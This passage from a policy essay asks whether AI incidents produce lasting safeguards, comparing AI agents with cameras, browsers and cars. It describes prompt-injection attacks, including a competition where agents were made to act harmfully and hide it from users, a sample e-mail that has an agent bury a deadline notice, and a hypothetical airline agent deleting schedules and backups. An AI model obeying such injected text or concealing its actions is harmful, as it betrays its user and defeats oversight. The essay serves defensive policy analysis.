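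The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a halt to frontier AI development. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the book's website, argues that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy mistake that people could survive. Any disaster people can learn from would therefore come from a much weaker system, and they may learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies might argue that they needed to move faster to build better defences against pandemics.

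The same page gives an example of a shock that led to a drastic but largely unrelated policy. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. A small AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government were ready to propose one. Such a ban would fit Kingdon's account of policy windows, but it would not be learning in Birkland's sense, because it would not follow from what caused the disaster. The five technology cases cannot settle this part of the debate, because they are evidence about whether a crisis leads to a remedy for the flaw it exposed, and none of those flaws was an early sign of a much greater danger.

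In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that society should prepare for AI failures as well as try to prevent them. They expect AI to improve quickly, but think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society cannot rely only on restricting models or training them to behave well. They call resilience the most neglected defence and argue that institutions need serious reform. For AI agents, resilience could mean keeping backups that an agent cannot delete, or having banks delay unusually large transfers.

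Resilience may now be less neglected, at least in funding. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it, though that doesn't guarantee the money will be spent well. But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that AI is spreading through American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

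Better filtering now stops enormous botnet attacks, but potential victims pay for it, and the makers of the cameras used in botnets have the same incentives as before. If a warning shot leads only to better defences, AI developers may likewise have little more reason to be careful.

### Which earlier products agents resemble

An agent has several parts, and different people control them.

| Part | Closest earlier case | Who can fix what is already in use | Main difficulty |
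|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent | Windows and Chrome | The company that runs it | Protection can make the agent less useful |
| Open-weight agent | Old cameras and routers | Each user | The developer cannot change or recall copies |
| Add-ons | Browser extensions | The agent's maker, to some extent | Criminals return with new ones |
| Access to accounts and files | Router settings | The user or employer | Few people know how much access is safe |

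A hosted agent's model runs on a company's own computers, so the company can change it for all users at once. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a weaker model answer questions on some sensitive topics, including cybersecurity. This affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The filters for the next version, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), blocked fewer harmless requests. Users did not have to install anything, so this kind of control is even stronger than Microsoft's control of Windows in 2004. But Microsoft turned its firewall on only after three years and several worms, so a company that can fix a problem quickly will not necessarily do so.

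Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Its developer can publish a safer version but cannot change the copies people already have, much like a camera maker that has no way to send updates. Honest users have a better reason to upgrade than camera owners do, because a new model is often more capable as well as safer, but a criminal can keep using the old one indefinitely.

Criminals can write, buy or hijack add-ons for AI agents, as they did with browser extensions. OpenClaw's maintainers can scan the skills on their own site, but they have less power than Google, which can make Chrome refuse extensions from outside its own store. Users of a free agent like OpenClaw can install skills from other places and even change the agent's code.

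### Who bears the harm and who can act

Prompt injection often harms the person using the agent, for instance when an attacker steals their e-mail. This gives agent makers a stronger commercial reason to prevent it than camera makers had to prevent botnets. The incentive is weaker if users don't notice the attack.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with support from AI developers and government institutes. Participants usually had to make an agent do something harmful and also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. They succeeded 8,648 times across the competition. In one scenario, a marketing e-mail told an agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent mail. The user would see a normal-looking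 summary and miss the deadline. It is hard for buyers to choose a safer product when they cannot see such failures.

Agents can also harm outsiders, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. In that respect they resemble hijacked cameras.

Responsibility is less clear with AI agents than it was with the Jeep. If an agent pays a fake invoice, the company that made the model may blame the one that built the agent around it, which may blame the employer for allowing payments without approval. Fiat Chrysler could not shift blame nearly as easily, because it had sold the whole vehicle.

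Regulators can find the companies behind the main hosted agents, but they can't find most developers of malicious extensions. However, no American agency seems able to order a recall of AI agents the way NHTSA can for cars. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that make false promises, but this would do little for people who don't use the agents.

### Whether prompt injection has a cheap, checkable fix

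Unique passwords were unusually well suited to regulation because they cost little, were easy to check for, and still worked when attackers knew they were in use.

Programmers found a similarly good fix for an older problem, SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website pasted a visitor's text into a command, the visitor could add their own instruction, such as one to list every customer. Programmers solved this by setting the command's structure first and adding the visitor's text separately, so that the database would never treat the text as an instruction.

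*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why separating commands from data, which works in SQL, does not work inside a language model. Ordinary language lacks SQL's strict grammar, which lets a program tell the two apart.

Developers can still make models much harder to fool. In the Gray Swan competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would usually know less about the agent's task, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn.

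However, an attacker can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite another test of Opus 4.5, in which an automated attacker succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, the probability that at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed would be over 99 percent (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The lower figure of 63 percent suggests that some tasks were much harder to attack than others, but it is still far too high for an agent that handles money.

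Newer models vary widely in how often attacks on them succeed. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of business tasks from the security company PromptArmor, reports attack success rates of 2.4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 10 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4 percent for xAI's Grok 4.5. The ranking may depend on which attacks the company chose, but the gap is large enough that some developers could probably do much better.

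A regulator could not simply require a low attack success rate on a fixed test. One group of researchers, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, tested twelve published defences, most of which had reported almost no successful attacks. Attacks that the group designed for each defence beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard stopped every attack from a fixed set, but attacks that adapted to it succeeded 28 percent of the time. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) says that relying on fixed sets creates "a false sense of security". An agent's test score can become misleading as soon as attackers study the product, unlike an inspector's finding that a camera has a unique password.

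A more promising approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow malicious instructions, and to put ordinary software between the model and its tools. If the florist's newsletter contains an instruction for Maria's agent to forward her bank statements to a certain address, the model may try to send them, but the software first checks where the address came from. It blocks the message because the address came from the newsletter and not from Maria.

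CaMeL is a system that works roughly this way. In its developers' tests, it blocked every attack of the kind it was meant to stop. The agent completed 77 percent of its tasks with CaMeL, compared with 84 percent without it. It also processed about 2.8 times as much text, which makes it more expensive to run.

Narisetty and colleagues tested a related system, Progent, which checks each action against a set of rules. It reduced the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. An attack they designed to get around it succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. These results are encouraging, but they come from tests with one fairly weak model and one type of custom attack, so a more determined attacker might do better.

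*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports placing protection outside the model. An automated attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but a filter written in ordinary code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But the filter only had to stop the model from revealing planted secrets, and code can recognise a known secret much more easily than a dishonest payment.

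Protection can also greatly limit what weaker agents can do. In *CapLite* (2026), agents built on small models completed only 25.6 percent of ordinary tasks with the full defence. Removing the defence's main checking component raised the completion rate by 5.6 percentage points but let 106 of 7,432 attacks succeed.

The closest earlier safeguard is the Windows firewall, which blocked dangerous connections without fixing the flaws behind it. A comparable rule could cover any AI agent that reads text from strangers. By default, software outside the model would have to check the agent's action, or ask the user, before the agent sent private data to a new recipient, spent money or deleted backups. An inspector could confirm that this safeguard is switched on. Judging whether it allows the right actions would be harder, much like deciding which network services a camera needs. Companies would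 also have a reason to weaken the safeguard, because it makes agents less convenient.

Regular attacks by independent testers could supplement such a rule. Gray Swan had held its competition six times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), with new rounds intended to keep the attacks current. AI developers also sponsor a public bounty for attacks on agent products. But they take part voluntarily and could stop if the results became embarrassing.

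### Two hypothetical incidents

The earlier cases suggest that whether an incident leads to lasting safeguards may depend more on who is harmed and which regulator is responsible than on the total cost. Two incidents with the same cost could therefore lead to different safeguards.

In the first, criminals buy a receipt-sorting add-on with 300,000 users. They release an update that makes users' agents hand over login codes, then steal an average of $200 from each user, or $60 million in total. In the second, an airline's agent follows an instruction hidden in a supplier's document and deletes the crew schedule and its backups. The cancelled flights cost the airline $60 million.

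| Time after the incident | Theft through an add-on | Failure at the airline |
|---|---|---|
| One month | The agent's maker removes the add-on and improves its scans; legislators demand answers | The airline cuts its agents' access; the agent's maker releases a fix; officials open an inquiry |
| Two years | Stricter rules for add-ons, perhaps a settlement over false promises; criminals use new methods | Lawsuits over who pays; business contracts require separate backups; guidance or draft rules for airlines |
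| Seven years | Probably no special law, though general product security laws may help | Perhaps a binding rule for aviation, with little effect on consumer agents |

The theft resembles the extension scandals. Its victims are scattered, many may not know how they lost their money, and removing the add-on makes the problem look solved. The airline, by contrast, is a single large customer with lawyers, and it can refuse to renew its contract. Television crews can film its stranded passengers, and aviation already has regulators that can add requirements to existing rules, as the UN forum did for cars.

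The airline's case could still fail to produce a lasting safeguard. The airline might first describe the failure as an ordinary computer outage, the kind of confusion Elmore expects. If investigators took a year to trace the hidden instruction, there might be little pressure left for a new rule. The airline could also ban one agent and buy another with the same weakness.

The predictions for the first month are the most reliable, because companies in nearly all the earlier cases quickly fixed or removed the product in the news. The seven-year predictions rest mainly on the cases involving cars and connected devices, and the politics of AI could turn out quite differently.

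### How the speed of AI changes the timetable

Seven years is a long time in AI. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) in November. At that rate, it would release more than thirty further versions in seven years.

Development may also be getting faster. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. If agents also improved 1.9 times as fast, they would change as much in seven years as they would have in about 13 at the old pace. This is only a rough illustration, since faster research may not speed up products by the same amount.

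A slow rule could arrive after people have given agents far more access to their money and work. It could also address a weakness that attackers no longer need, as happened with routers when attackers moved from default passwords to software flaws. Kapoor and colleagues give some reason to expect more time, because organisations may take years to use what new models can do. But even if adoption is slower than progress in AI, it can still be faster than the development of safeguards, as Pendleton and colleagues think it already has been in critical infrastructure.

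Because hosted agents are replaced quickly, a rule on them could protect almost every user within months of taking effect, unlike a rule on new cameras. Most of the delay would come from writing the rule.

Governments could shorten that delay by using existing laws instead of spending years drafting and passing new ones. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may cover many agents sold as software, and officials could publish guidance on prompt injection before the Act's design rules apply. California could use the frameworks that SB 53 requires to check whether developers keep their promises about containing models. Neither option would cover every kind of agent.

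The evidence from 2026 on how quickly governments and companies respond is mixed. In September, two months after the most serious break-ins, *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) described governments as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting". Anthropic reacted sooner, raising its published estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after the incidents came to light. This suggests that the company took the evidence seriously, but the new rating does not restrict what it can build.

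Public concern could also speed up legislation. Elmore believes most people already distrust the AI industry but do not treat AI as their most important issue. An incident could make it their top issue for a few months, which might be long enough to pass a bill already before Congress but probably not to draft one from scratch.
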